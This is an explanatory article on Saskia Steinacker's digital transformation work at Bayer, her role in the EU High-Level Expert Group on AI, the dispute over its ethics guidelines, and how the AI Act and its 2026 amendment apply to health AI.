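# Saskia Steinacker: her work at Bayer, her part in the EU's expert group on AI, and her views on AI rules

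## Her career at Bayer and her public appointments

Saskia Steinacker is a technology executive who spent about twenty years at the German life science company Bayer and led its digital transformation, the use of data and software to change a company's products, operations and ways of working. Since November 2024 she has worked for the academic publisher Springer Nature, where she is now Chief Product Officer. Her views on AI rules are on record largely because she was an industry member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2020. The group advised the European Commission, and its work fed into the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. She could therefore speak about regulation both as an adviser to the regulator and as a manager who had to get AI projects running at a company that sells medicines and seeds.

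Most public information about her career comes from speaker biographies and from interviews in which she describes her own work. The biographies agree well on dates, but the results of her work are much harder to judge because almost all descriptions of them come from her and her employers.

### Education and posts

Steinacker holds a diploma in communication design from Ecosign Academy and a master's in business administration from Liverpool University. Springer Nature's *Executive Team* page lists marketing as the subject of her master's. When an interviewer asked her in 2019 how she had ended up in digital policy, she said that she had always wanted to develop better business solutions for customers, which required IT, and that a soft spot for programming had helped. She called herself "a bit of a geek". Her answer is in dotmagazine's *Digital Transformation and AI*, an English version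 of two interviews that eco, the German internet industry association, published that August and September.

Constellation Research, an American technology research firm, gives the most detailed account of Steinacker's first thirteen years at Bayer in its short profile, *Saskia Steinacker*. She joined the company in 2004 and, according to the trade magazine MM+M, started in marketing at the Leverkusen offices. Her marketing posts ranged from "Multichannel Marketer" to head of dialog marketing for Diabetes Care, where she redesigned how the unit dealt with its customers and launched a customer relationship management program, a system for recording and planning contacts with each customer. She then moved to IT, where she headed the marketing and sales IT unit of Bayer North America and, from 2013 to 2016, the global digital IT function. According to the profile, she cut the time to market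 "significantly" in both IT jobs, but it gives no figure.

In February 2017 she became Head of Digital Excellence, working closely with Bayer's Board of Management, the company's top executive body. Constellation Research and NOAH Conference's speaker book *NOAH Berlin 2018* (2018) give the title as "Digital Excellence", while dotmagazine gives "Digital Transformation" for the same month. The date and duties match, so this looks like one job whose name changed. From October 2019 she was Head Strategy & Digital Transformation, according to PharmaBoardroom's *Saskia Steinacker*. Springer Nature gives her final rank at Bayer as Senior Vice President.

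Steinacker worked at Bayer for more than 15 years, but she was Senior Vice President for strategy and digital transformation for only about five of them. The author note under her own article of May 2026 wrongly says she held that position for over 15 years, and Tech Europe's *Saskia Steinacker*, a conference biography from the same season, repeats the claim word for word. The number may come from the announcement of her move in 2024, which credited her with over 15 years of experience in digital transformation generally.

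That announcement, *Springer Nature creates role of Chief Digital Officer* (2024), came out on 24 October 2024. She started on 1 November as the publisher's first Chief Digital Officer, reporting to the chief executive, Frank Vrancken Peeters. Her task was to bring together the teams that build digital products for researchers, authors, editors and reviewers, including the company's new peer review platform, Snapp. DLD's *Saskia Steinacker*, a speaker page for a Munich conference in January 2026, still lists her as Chief Digital Officer. By 21 May 2026 she was signing as Chief Product Officer, and Springer Nature still listed her under that title in November 2026.

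The May article is the best evidence of how she now talks about AI. In *Building trust at scale*, Steinacker (2026) argues that a publisher has to decide deliberately which steps to automate and which to leave to people, and that editorial responsibility belongs with people. In support, she reports that Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions and published 539,000 primary research articles in 2025. Its AI tools contributed to 586,000 recommendations to transfer a manuscript to another journal and to 427,000 suggestions of reviewers. She concludes that manuscripts find the right journal more often, reviewers are less burdened and decisions come sooner. The counts show that the tools are heavily used but don't establish these benefits, because the article doesn't report how often editors accepted a suggestion or how many days a decision now takes.

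### Digital transformation at Bayer

When Steinacker took over the digital program, Bayer had three divisions (Pharmaceuticals, Consumer Health and Crop Science) and a smaller Animal Health unit. The NOAH Conference speaker book lists nearly 100,000 employees and about €35 billion in revenue for 2017. Her transformation team had ten people, according to MM+M.

A team of ten cannot build software for a company of that size, so her job was mostly to get the divisions to do it. She worked through a cross-company body, which she called the Digital Excellence Council in *Bayer's digital transformation journey*, an interview with the consulting firm Capgemini. It had one sponsor from the Board of Management, along with executives from the divisions, the countries and group-wide functions such as IT, and its work ranged from infrastructure and data to partnerships and the "digital mindset" of staff.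 In the 2019 eco interviews, she said she headed a Digital Transformation Board, which included four members of the Board of Management, the Chief Information Officer, and the people in charge of IT and digital transformation in each division. The second body may have replaced the first, or it may have been the same one, enlarged and renamed, in which case the program had gained considerable influence at the top of the company.

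Steinacker told eco that her digital work at Bayer took persistence, because people in a business that has been successful so far do not always feel pressure to act, and diplomacy, because so many parties had to agree. She thought the greatest danger was that management would give digital work lower priority because its returns come later than those of the day-to-day business. She argued that companies that let this happen would have change forced on them from outside, as Amazon had done to retail and Airbnb to hotels. She also thought that a company that adopts a tool because it seems "fancy" can run impressive pilots and still end up with nothing, so each project had to serve a business need.

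The program had three aims, which she listed in the Capgemini interview: digitizing the customer experience, digitizing operations, and finding new business models.

Her examples of tools for customers were fairly modest. Bayer's myBETApp helped people with multiple sclerosis manage their injections, and its Skin Peace app calculated how much of a topical treatment a patient with eczema should apply. Farmers could use a tool that worked out the right time and dose of fertilizer or crop protection for every square meter of a field. She also said Bayer could run clinical trials in which patients stayed at home while smart devices monitored their health, but she didn't present this as something the company was already doing.

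The clearest example in operations is Bayer's pharmaceutical plant in Garbagnate, Italy, where the company introduced a scheduling program for the quality-control laboratory. Such a laboratory has to run many tests with a limited number of analysts and instruments, so the order of the work affects how quickly results come out. The program is based on a digital twin, a software model that planners keep up to date with the real facility, so they can test a schedule before committing people and machines to it. Steinacker said the aim was to improve the laboratory's performance, and added that the World Economic Forum had just recognized Garbagnate as one of nine world-leading smart factories. This recognition is one of the few judgments in this material from outside Bayer, but it applied to the whole site, and Steinacker gave no figure for what the scheduling program itself had saved.

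A second operations project involved AI some years before Bayer took up generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). Drug companies must collect and assess reports of side effects, a duty known as pharmacovigilance. Bayer signed a multi-year agreement with the services firm Genpact to develop machine learning that would process these reports faster. Work had begun, and Steinacker expected that it might also uncover new side effects earlier, though this was still only a hope.

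The search for new business models relied more on ways of organizing people than on any particular technology. In the "5×5" program, five employees from different functions and backgrounds worked together for five weeks on one business problem, then presented a solution, often a prototype, to a sponsor in the business unit. Steinacker said that Bayer had filed patents on some of the prototypes and launched new businesses out of the program, but she did not say how many or which. The program began in 2015, when she was running global digital IT, before she took up her 2017 post. Bayer also ran pilots of DevOps, which puts the people who write software and the people who run it in one team. In one pilot, research and IT staff jointly built a platform to help identify drug targets, the molecules in the body on which a new medicine might act. She reported better and faster results than in the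 traditional setup, but gave no numbers.

Bayer also looked for ideas outside the company. Its G4A program, originally Grants4Apps, offered start-ups money, coaching and office space. Its LifeScience iHUB in Silicon Valley, founded in 2015, worked with technology companies on sensors, machine learning and apps. The partnership mentioned most often is with Turbine, a Budapest start-up that had collaborated with Bayer since 2016, according to MM+M. Turbine's software simulates how cancer cells behave and respond to active substances, so researchers can run some experiments on a computer first.

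Steinacker told eco that such simulation mattered to a drug company because developing a medicine takes more than ten years and can cost a billion euros, and by her figure fewer than one in a hundred attempts succeed. She said that in 2019 Bayer was also working on early diagnosis software to recognize patterns of CTEPH, a rare lung disease. For precision medicine, it was developing an algorithm to find cancers that stem from a particular genetic change, NTRK gene fusion, because special treatments exist for them. All of these were still in development when she described them. She said she was most impressed by a farming project in India, where a team had used drones for pollination in rice seed production, for the first time by her account. She credited the project with bringing farmers more income.

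She put much of her effort into working with staff. She divided employees into the excited, the undecided and the resistant, and said that Bayer adapted its messages to each group instead of sending everyone the same daily email. A "Digital Innovation Award" gave good projects some visibility inside the company. Bayer also offered courses on subjects such as AI and blockchain, and ran a reverse-mentoring scheme in which younger employees taught managers about new technology.

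When Capgemini asked Steinacker how she measured success, she mentioned completion rates for digital training and gains in efficiency, but said the key measure was whether Bayer managed to roll out its business strategies and new models. That is a sensible standard, but she did not report a result against it. The interviewers were not inclined to press her, since Capgemini sells advice on digital transformation and eco was questioning a member of its own presidency committee. The interviews are good evidence of what Bayer was trying to do and how she thought about it, but they contain little beyond her word on whether the program succeeded.

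### Associations, an award and the Digital Council

Besides her seat on eco's presidency committee, Steinacker is a member of the national board of the YMCA of the USA, according to PharmaBoardroom. Her biographies also mention mentoring in programs for underprivileged women. Springer Nature says the World Economic Forum appointed her to an expert group on AI, but gives neither the group's name nor a date.

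According to PharmaBoardroom, Steinacker also won "Digital Leader of the Year" at the Women in IT Awards in 2019. The awards had more than one edition that year, and she did not win at the British one. Fair Play Talks' *Information Age reveals 2019 winners of Women in IT Awards UK* (2019) lists Amy Johnson of the water company Anglian Water as the winner of that category in London. The organizer's *2019 Winners* (2019) page covers another edition with the same category, and the nominees for its other prizes included SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Lufthansa. Steinacker more likely won her award at that edition, given how many German companies were involved.

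Steinacker was not one of the ten members of the German government's Digital Council, an advisory body that began work in August 2018. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *E-governance expert Peter Parycek appointed to the Digital Council* (2018) lists all ten. No evidence has been found that she joined later.

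## The EU expert group on AI and her part in it

Steinacker served on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which worked from June 2018 to July 2020 and produced four documents. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) includes "Saskia Steinacker, Bayer" in the list of members at the end, but it is much harder to establish what she did in the group.

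### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission invited applications between 9 March and 9 April 2018, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and picked 52 experts, as it announced that June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). AlgorithmWatch, a German organization that studies automated decisions, held one of the seats until that October. It counted 30 men and 22 women among the experts.

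In an answer to the European Parliament, Breton (2022), then the EU commissioner for the internal market, explained that the selection criteria depended on whom an applicant represented. All applicants had to know AI and its applications. Those who applied in a personal capacity also had to declare their interests so that the Commission could check for conflicts. For those sent by an organization, the Commission considered their competence, experience and rank. Steinacker probably joined as Bayer's representative, and her post gave her the necessary rank. If so, the Commission chose her partly because she could speak for a company, and did not expect her to be free of business interests.

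When members left, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, choosing people of a similar background where possible. Of the final group's 50 members, 23 came from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Bayer was the only big drug maker on the December 2018 list, which also included Airbus, Bosch, Google, IBM, Nokia and SAP.

### How the group worked

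The Commission asked the group for two documents: ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments. It also wanted the group to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join.

At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, the members split into two working groups, one for each document, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Sioli, the Commission director responsible, wrote in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* that the ethics discussion had shown a common desire for simple and practical guidelines. Commission slides for a meeting in Helsinki show that by October there were smaller sub-groups, each led by a "rapporteur". In November the Commission told all members to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups and asked for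 more written contributions.

Steinacker therefore presumably helped write for two sub-groups, but no known record shows which ones she joined or what she contributed. The group published its texts collectively, so no passage can be credited to her.

Steinacker and all the other members signed the guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes the procedure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The members had to aim for consensus, and anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Their signatures covered the document as a whole, and according to its first page, not every member necessarily agreed with every statement.

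The group found it hard to agree. Köszegi, a professor of labor science and a fellow member, called the discussions "intense, difficult and at times emotional". The schedule added to the difficulty, because the group had nine months to finish the guidelines while also working on the recommendations. Smuha compares the group with a Commission group on digital change and labor markets, which also had nine months but only nine members.

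### The four documents

#### Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, April 2019

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had combined law and ethics in one component, and critics objected that this blurred the difference between them. At worst, a company might have concluded that good principles could replace legal duties. The group responded by separating the two and repeating that the voluntary guidelines did not replace regulation.

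The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. These principles are too general to guide an engineer, so the group derived seven requirements from them. The table paraphrases the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

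| Requirement | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone can oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for failures |
| Privacy and data governance | The organization protects personal data, checks data quality and controls access |
| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are, and can get an explanation of its decisions |
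| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider the effects on society, the environment and future generations |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress |

The requirements can conflict. For example, testing a system for bias may require personal data that privacy rules would make unavailable. Commenters had asked for help with such cases, and the group added a section on trade-offs. The group told developers not to go ahead with a system in its existing form if they could find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

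#### Policy and investment recommendations, June 2019

The second document came out on 26 June 2019 and was meant for EU institutions and national governments. Its 33 recommendations covered four areas, which WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists as people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research.

This text went further toward binding law than the guidelines did. According to Smuha, the group asked governments to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group also opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens.

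DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a technology industry association whose director sat in the group, supported the overall approach but disagreed with some of the recommendations. Access Now, a digital rights organization that also had a seat, complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights standards.

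#### ALTAI, July 2020

The third document was the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that organizations can use to check their own AI systems against the seven requirements. The group had included a first version in the guidelines.

The questions in the December 2018 draft show how the method works. One question under human oversight was whether a self-learning system had a "stop button". Under robustness, one was: "Is the data representative enough of the case to be solved?" Others were what would happen if the system gave wrong results, and whether anyone had defined and tested a fallback plan. The group later reworded and shortened the list, so these questions are not in ALTAI's final wording.

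Bayer's software for detecting the rare lung disease CTEPH can serve as an example, although there is no public evidence that Bayer applied these questions to it. The word "robustness" alone gives developers very little guidance. To answer the question about data, they would compare the patients whose scans trained the software with the patients whom hospitals will examine with it. If the training data lacks older people or scans from a certain type of scanner, they have found a specific problem. To answer the question about wrong results, they would have to decide who reviews a scan that the software has passed as normal.

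The group had wanted to test the list on four cases, including medical diagnosis and treatment, before publishing it, but ran out of time. It instead proposed a public pilot, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organizations could answer an online survey or send comments through the AI Alliance, and DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* also mentions fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

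Steinacker told eco during the pilot that Bayer was "of course" involved. She did not say which system Bayer tested or whether the test changed anything, and no published account of Bayer's feedback is known.

The pilot led the group to cut overlapping questions, let users skip those that did not apply, and separate legal obligations from recommendations, as it reports in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI). These changes make the list easier for a company to use but do not make its answers more reliable, because ALTAI is a self-assessment in which an organization picks the questions it considers relevant and answers them itself.

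#### Sectoral considerations, July 2020

The last document applied the 2019 recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. It drew on workshops the group held in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which had made the use of AI in healthcare more pressing. According to *HLEGAI Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation.com, participants in all three sectors wanted AI to be transparent, explainable and safe, and to reduce existing biases. They also worried about a shortage of skills and about data that was poor, unavailable or impossible to combine.

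DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) lists a lack of skills, shared data and digital infrastructure as the main obstacles for healthcare. Shared data matters particularly for a product like Bayer's CTEPH software, because a single hospital is unlikely to have many scans of a rare disease. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, also concluded from the workshops that existing law protected Europeans well in most cases, but the summary on AI-Regulation.com puts more weight on the need for safeguards.

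### What Steinacker said about AI in 2019

Steinacker said in the eco interviews in dotmagazine that she joined the group because she wanted society as a whole to debate digital technology, and both she and Bayer wanted to take part. She said that people had good reason to fear AI, and called the loss of human autonomy to machines, restrictions on data protection and the effect on jobs "real dangers".

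She thought guidelines should take these fears seriously and dispel them, so that society would accept AI. But she warned the EU against rules that would drive technological progress elsewhere. She said that "the right balance is important" and was convinced that Europe could be a pioneer in AI ethics.

This argument has some tension in it. If the dangers are real, calming people's fears is justified only once somebody has reduced the dangers, and voluntary guidelines do that only as far as companies follow them. Steinacker presented the assessment list as a way for companies to test what trustworthy AI meant in practice, which is a partial answer. She did not say what should happen if a company did badly in its own test, or which rules would drive progress out of Europe.

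Her view was also close to the group's official one. The group had already argued in its 2018 draft that people would take up AI only if they could trust it, and that ethics should not stifle innovation. We can therefore learn little from the interview about any position she took in the group's disagreements.

She made a similar case at the AI Everything summit in Dubai, where Bayer was looking for opportunities in healthcare and farming. Channel Post MEA's *Bayer champions digital transformation* quotes her as calling AI a source of "huge excitement and understandable apprehension". She said people had to shape the technology so that users could trust it, including by protecting their data rights. Her example was again the CTEPH software, which was meant to help radiologists read CT scans. The article includes no comments from her on jobs or the risk of too much regulation.

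### The dispute over industry's influence

The most serious criticism of the group came from one of its members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He said industry representatives had removed the guidelines' "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out.

Klöver and Fanta report Metzinger's account in *No red lines*. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draw up the red lines. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Metzinger later said in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the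 term stayed, and that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had told him to remove references to "non-negotiable" uses.

Metzinger had already made this complaint before the guidelines came out. In his slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March 2019, he described them as "strongly industry-dominated" and noted that the non-negotiable red lines were gone (Metzinger 2019). Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, another member, supported him. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

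Several of the proposed red lines stayed in the guidelines as "critical concerns", including covert AI systems and lethal autonomous weapons. The guidelines also kept the rule against going ahead without an acceptable trade-off. Unlike a red line, however, a concern leaves the decision to the developer. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

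Critics blamed the group's make-up. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including those from business associations, and four ethics experts among the original 52 members. EUobserver reported that internal documents showed the Commission had originally planned to include more civil society experts and fewer companies. Breton replied that the group's work went well beyond ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl praised the group as very diverse.

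Smuha offered a stronger defense, which was that no camp could impose its views on the others because the group worked by consensus. This is a good argument against the idea that industry could write whatever it liked. For instance, when Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. It is a weaker answer to Metzinger, who complained about a deletion, because a group that wants everyone's agreement is vulnerable to members who threaten to walk out. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held nearly half the seats, so the supporters of red lines could not have counted on winning.

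Industry was not behind every cut. The draft had discussed long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control, and the final version reduced this to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw over that passage. Smuha also says that opinions on the most disputed points, including this one, often did not divide by industry, academia and civil society.

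More broadly, Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant encouraging debates about ethics to delay or prevent laws. The guidelines did not prevent a law, since the group itself recommended exploring binding rules less than three months later and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It is harder to say whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, which suited companies that wanted no new rules.

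Neither Klöver and Fanta nor EUobserver names Steinacker in connection with the red lines, and she did not mention the red lines in her 2019 remarks. She was on the industry side of the group, but it is not known whether she supported the threat to leave, opposed it or stayed out of the argument.

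## Her advice to drug companies before the AI Act, and what the law became

Soon after the expert group finished its work, Steinacker wrote *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* for the trade publication PharmaBoardroom, advising other drug companies to prepare for binding rules. The article is undated, but she mentions that ALTAI, the group's self-assessment questionnaire, is already online, and she expects the EU's AI law in the first quarter of 2021. She almost certainly wrote it in the second half of 2020, after the Commission published its White Paper on AI but before it proposed a law.

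### Her case for preparing early

Steinacker argued that AI brings risks of its own to healthcare. She was answering a view she often heard from peers at other companies, who felt that people in healthcare were "ethical by nature" and already had plenty of regulation. An algorithm's data may be faulty, biased, inconsistent, incomplete or too scarce. The software may lack technical robustness, or its owner may neglect it once it is in use. She argued that such flaws can very quickly make an algorithm unethical and put patients at risk.

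She did not explain how the harm comes about. If radiologists at two hospitals label the same finding differently, for example, software trained on both sets of scans learns from contradictory labels and may overlook sick patients. Neglect can cause harm more slowly. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images may differ from those the software learned from, and the software can become less accurate without anyone noticing. A pill does not change in this way after approval, so a company used to the rules for pills may not think to check.

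This is a good argument for taking particular care with AI, but it does not show that existing law failed to require such care. Steinacker did not discuss medical device law, which already required makers of diagnostic software to show that it was safe and worked. She also did not describe a case in which regulated software had harmed someone. In 2026, the main dispute is still whether device law is enough for AI.

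Her advice drew on the industry's experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which had taken companies a lot of money and organization to implement. She expected the AI law to be "in the same league". She advised managers to make sure the whole organization, including its leadership, knew the law was coming, and to set aside resources in their plans for 2021. She also advised them to work out processes for requirements such as transparency and to train their employees.

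She left open whether a company needs an ethics committee. Some companies were considering one, while others feared it would become a bottleneck, because so many departments used AI and wanted to reach the market quickly. "Time will tell", she wrote, and recommended adapting in short cycles. That was reasonable when nobody knew what the law would require, but she did not say who would have the authority to stop a project in a company without a committee.

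### The White Paper's test

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed stricter rules for riskier AI. In Steinacker's account, the full rules would apply only if both the sector and the use were high-risk. Healthcare, transport and the public sector were among the sectors that would count as high-risk. Regulators would also rate each application as high or low risk according to its intended use and its possible effect on people's lives.

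Because of the second part, the full rules would cover software that helps doctors decide on a treatment, but not a hospital's appointment software. Both are used in a high-risk sector, but a mistake in the appointment software will rarely injure anyone.

If an AI product met both conditions, the company would need a conformity assessment before launch, to check that the product met the legal requirements, and further assessments throughout the product's life. Steinacker pointed out that the rules would also cover the training data and the people who build and use the system, and would require extensive records.

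Steinacker called the question of how to determine risk "heavily and controversially debated". Some wanted broad rules, especially in healthcare, because even AI that looks harmless can do damage if nobody controls it. They also thought ethical limits could lead to more innovative products. Others feared that regulation would stifle innovation and preferred voluntary self-regulation, with a labeling system for most applications. She described both positions without choosing between them.

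### How the AI Act treats health AI

The AI Act kept the idea of grading rules by risk but dropped the test by sector. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, describes two ways for AI to count as high-risk.

Under the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. AI can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency or screening job applicants.

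Whether most medical software is high-risk under the AI Act depends on device law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a program that provides information for diagnosis or treatment usually needs a check by a notified body, an independent organization that a government has authorized to certify products. A program that needs this check is automatically high-risk if it uses AI. An appointment program isn't a medical device, so this rule doesn't cover it.

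One drawback is that mistakes in the device classes carry over into the AI Act. Bitkom's *Medical Device Regulation MDR IVDR*, a statement by the German digital industry association, criticizes the software classification rule for often putting even low-risk digital products in too high a class. If Bitkom is right, these products also face AI duties that their risks do not justify.

#### Bayer's lung disease software under both tests

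Bayer was still developing its CTEPH software at the time of the 2019 dotmagazine interviews, so the comparison assumes that the company later offered it in the EU to help radiologists make a diagnosis.

Under the White Paper's test, the sector is clearly high-risk. The use very probably is too, because a missed sign can delay treatment of a serious disease. Bayer could have argued that a radiologist still reads every scan and would catch the software's mistakes, and a regulator would have had to decide how much weight to give that argument.

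The AI Act leaves less room for this argument. Software that supports a diagnosis is a medical device in a class that a notified body must assess, and this is enough to make it high-risk under the Act. The radiologist's role matters later, when Bayer would have to show that people can oversee the system properly. Bayer would also have to manage risks, examine the training data for bias and gaps, document the software, have it keep logs, and show that it is accurate and secure.

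The result is the same under both tests, but the Act makes it easier to predict because a manufacturer needs to know its device class anyway.

#### Research and other uses in drug companies

The AI Act treats drug discovery very differently. Article 2 exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The cancer cell simulations that Bayer ran with Turbine would fall under the research exemption as long as they served only research.

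Some uses of AI, such as Bayer's project with Genpact to process reports of side effects, are neither research nor medical devices. The project might well have been high-risk under the White Paper's test, since the sector is health and a missed warning could hurt patients. It is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because such software is not normally a medical device and Annex III does not list it. The Act's strictest duties would then not apply, but drug law still governs how Bayer handles the reports.

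The Act therefore affects a company like Bayer mainly where it sells diagnostic software. Most of the AI it uses to find, test and monitor medicines is exempt or faces much lighter duties.

#### The delay of 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards, national authorities and testing arrangements were late.

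| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin, along with a duty to build up employees' knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties companies can skip because product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
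| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, a year later than planned |

The amendment also clarifies that if Bayer lawfully sold even one copy of the CTEPH software in the EU before 2 August 2028, it could keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changed the design. Software intended for public authorities has to comply by August 2030 in any case.

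This exemption spares manufacturers from recertifying products that work well, but it also gives a company that wants to keep the exemption a reason to put off a major improvement. That could lead to the kind of neglected software Steinacker warned about.

### Her expectations and the outcome

Steinacker was nearly right about the date of the proposal, which came in April 2021, a few weeks after the first quarter ended. She was passing on the general expectation in Brussels, so her accuracy is little evidence of foresight. Her suggestion to budget for 2021 turned out to be very early, since the high-risk duties for medical devices will begin more than seven years after she wrote. But companies that followed her advice had time to find out which of their systems the law would cover.

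She expected healthcare to be among the most affected sectors. That is true of companies that make diagnostic software and other AI-based devices, but less true of the drug companies she was addressing, because much of their AI falls outside the high-risk rules.

It is too soon to judge her comparison with the GDPR, because companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties and the full cost of those duties is unknown. The 2026 amendment gives the comparison some support. In it, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", but they blame late standards and late national preparations rather than the duties themselves.

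Her clearest wrong prediction was that ALTAI would likely form the basis for putting the law into practice. The Act relies instead on harmonized standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, a benefit that completing the ALTAI questionnaire does not provide. According to the European Parliament guide, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

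ALTAI's questions cover many of the same topics as the Act's duties, so a company that had answered them carefully would already have found some of its weak points.

Her advice to train staff came closest to what the law requires. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI have had a legal duty to address their employees' knowledge of it, long before the high-risk rules begin. The 2026 amendment softened this duty. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act does not require an ethics committee.

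### Her criticism of overlapping rules

Steinacker was more critical in a later interview with PharmaBoardroom, published by April 2024. She said that medical device rules, broader AI regulation and data privacy rules overlapped. Even if well-intentioned, she said, a framework this complex could inhibit innovation. She also feared that the 27 EU countries would interpret and apply the rules differently, which could undermine Europe's position in AI.

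She considered good data just as important. She thought Europe needed an infrastructure for sharing health data, with common standards and strong security, because too much of the data was stored separately. The EU has since adopted a law on sharing health data, the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025, but most of its rules on reusing patient data for research apply only from March 2029.

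Steinacker did not name any conflicting duties or a Bayer product that the rules had delayed. But her complaint was common in the industry, and others have made it in more detail.

#### The case for her complaint

The German medical technology association BVMed argues in a position paper that device law is already comprehensive, with requirements for safety and performance, checks by notified bodies, and obligations that continue after a product goes on sale. BVMed wants any further AI requirements built into this system so that companies do not face duplicate or conflicting duties. The German chambers of commerce similarly say in DIHK (2026), a statement on device law reform, that the AI Act adds complexity and leads to overlapping regulation of software.

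Her worry about national differences also has some support. TMF (2026), a statement from a German medical research network, reports that authorities and notified bodies interpret device law inconsistently. The statement is about device law, not the AI Act, but many of the same bodies will check medical AI. The 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising some AI systems but excludes AI in regulated products. National authorities will therefore still supervise medical AI, and the risk Steinacker described remains.

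Lawmakers have accepted part of the criticism. The amendment allows the Commission to limit specific AI duties where product law offers equal or better protection, and requires it to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplicate work. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk AI in place.

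#### The reply

Defenders of the Act say that product laws do not deal with the specific risks of AI. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU laws and found AI-specific requirements only in the machinery law, which covered only some aspects. The 12 very likely include device law, because the Act's main list of product laws had 12 entries at the time, two of them for medical devices and diagnostics. TÜV AI.Lab concludes that removing these sectors from the Act would amount to deregulation.

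The European Parliament and Council take a similar view in the amendment. They say the high-risk duties complement product law by addressing bias, unpredictable behavior, poor accuracy, attacks and lack of transparency. They also note that companies can build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. A medical device goes through one conformity assessment under device law, which includes the AI requirements.

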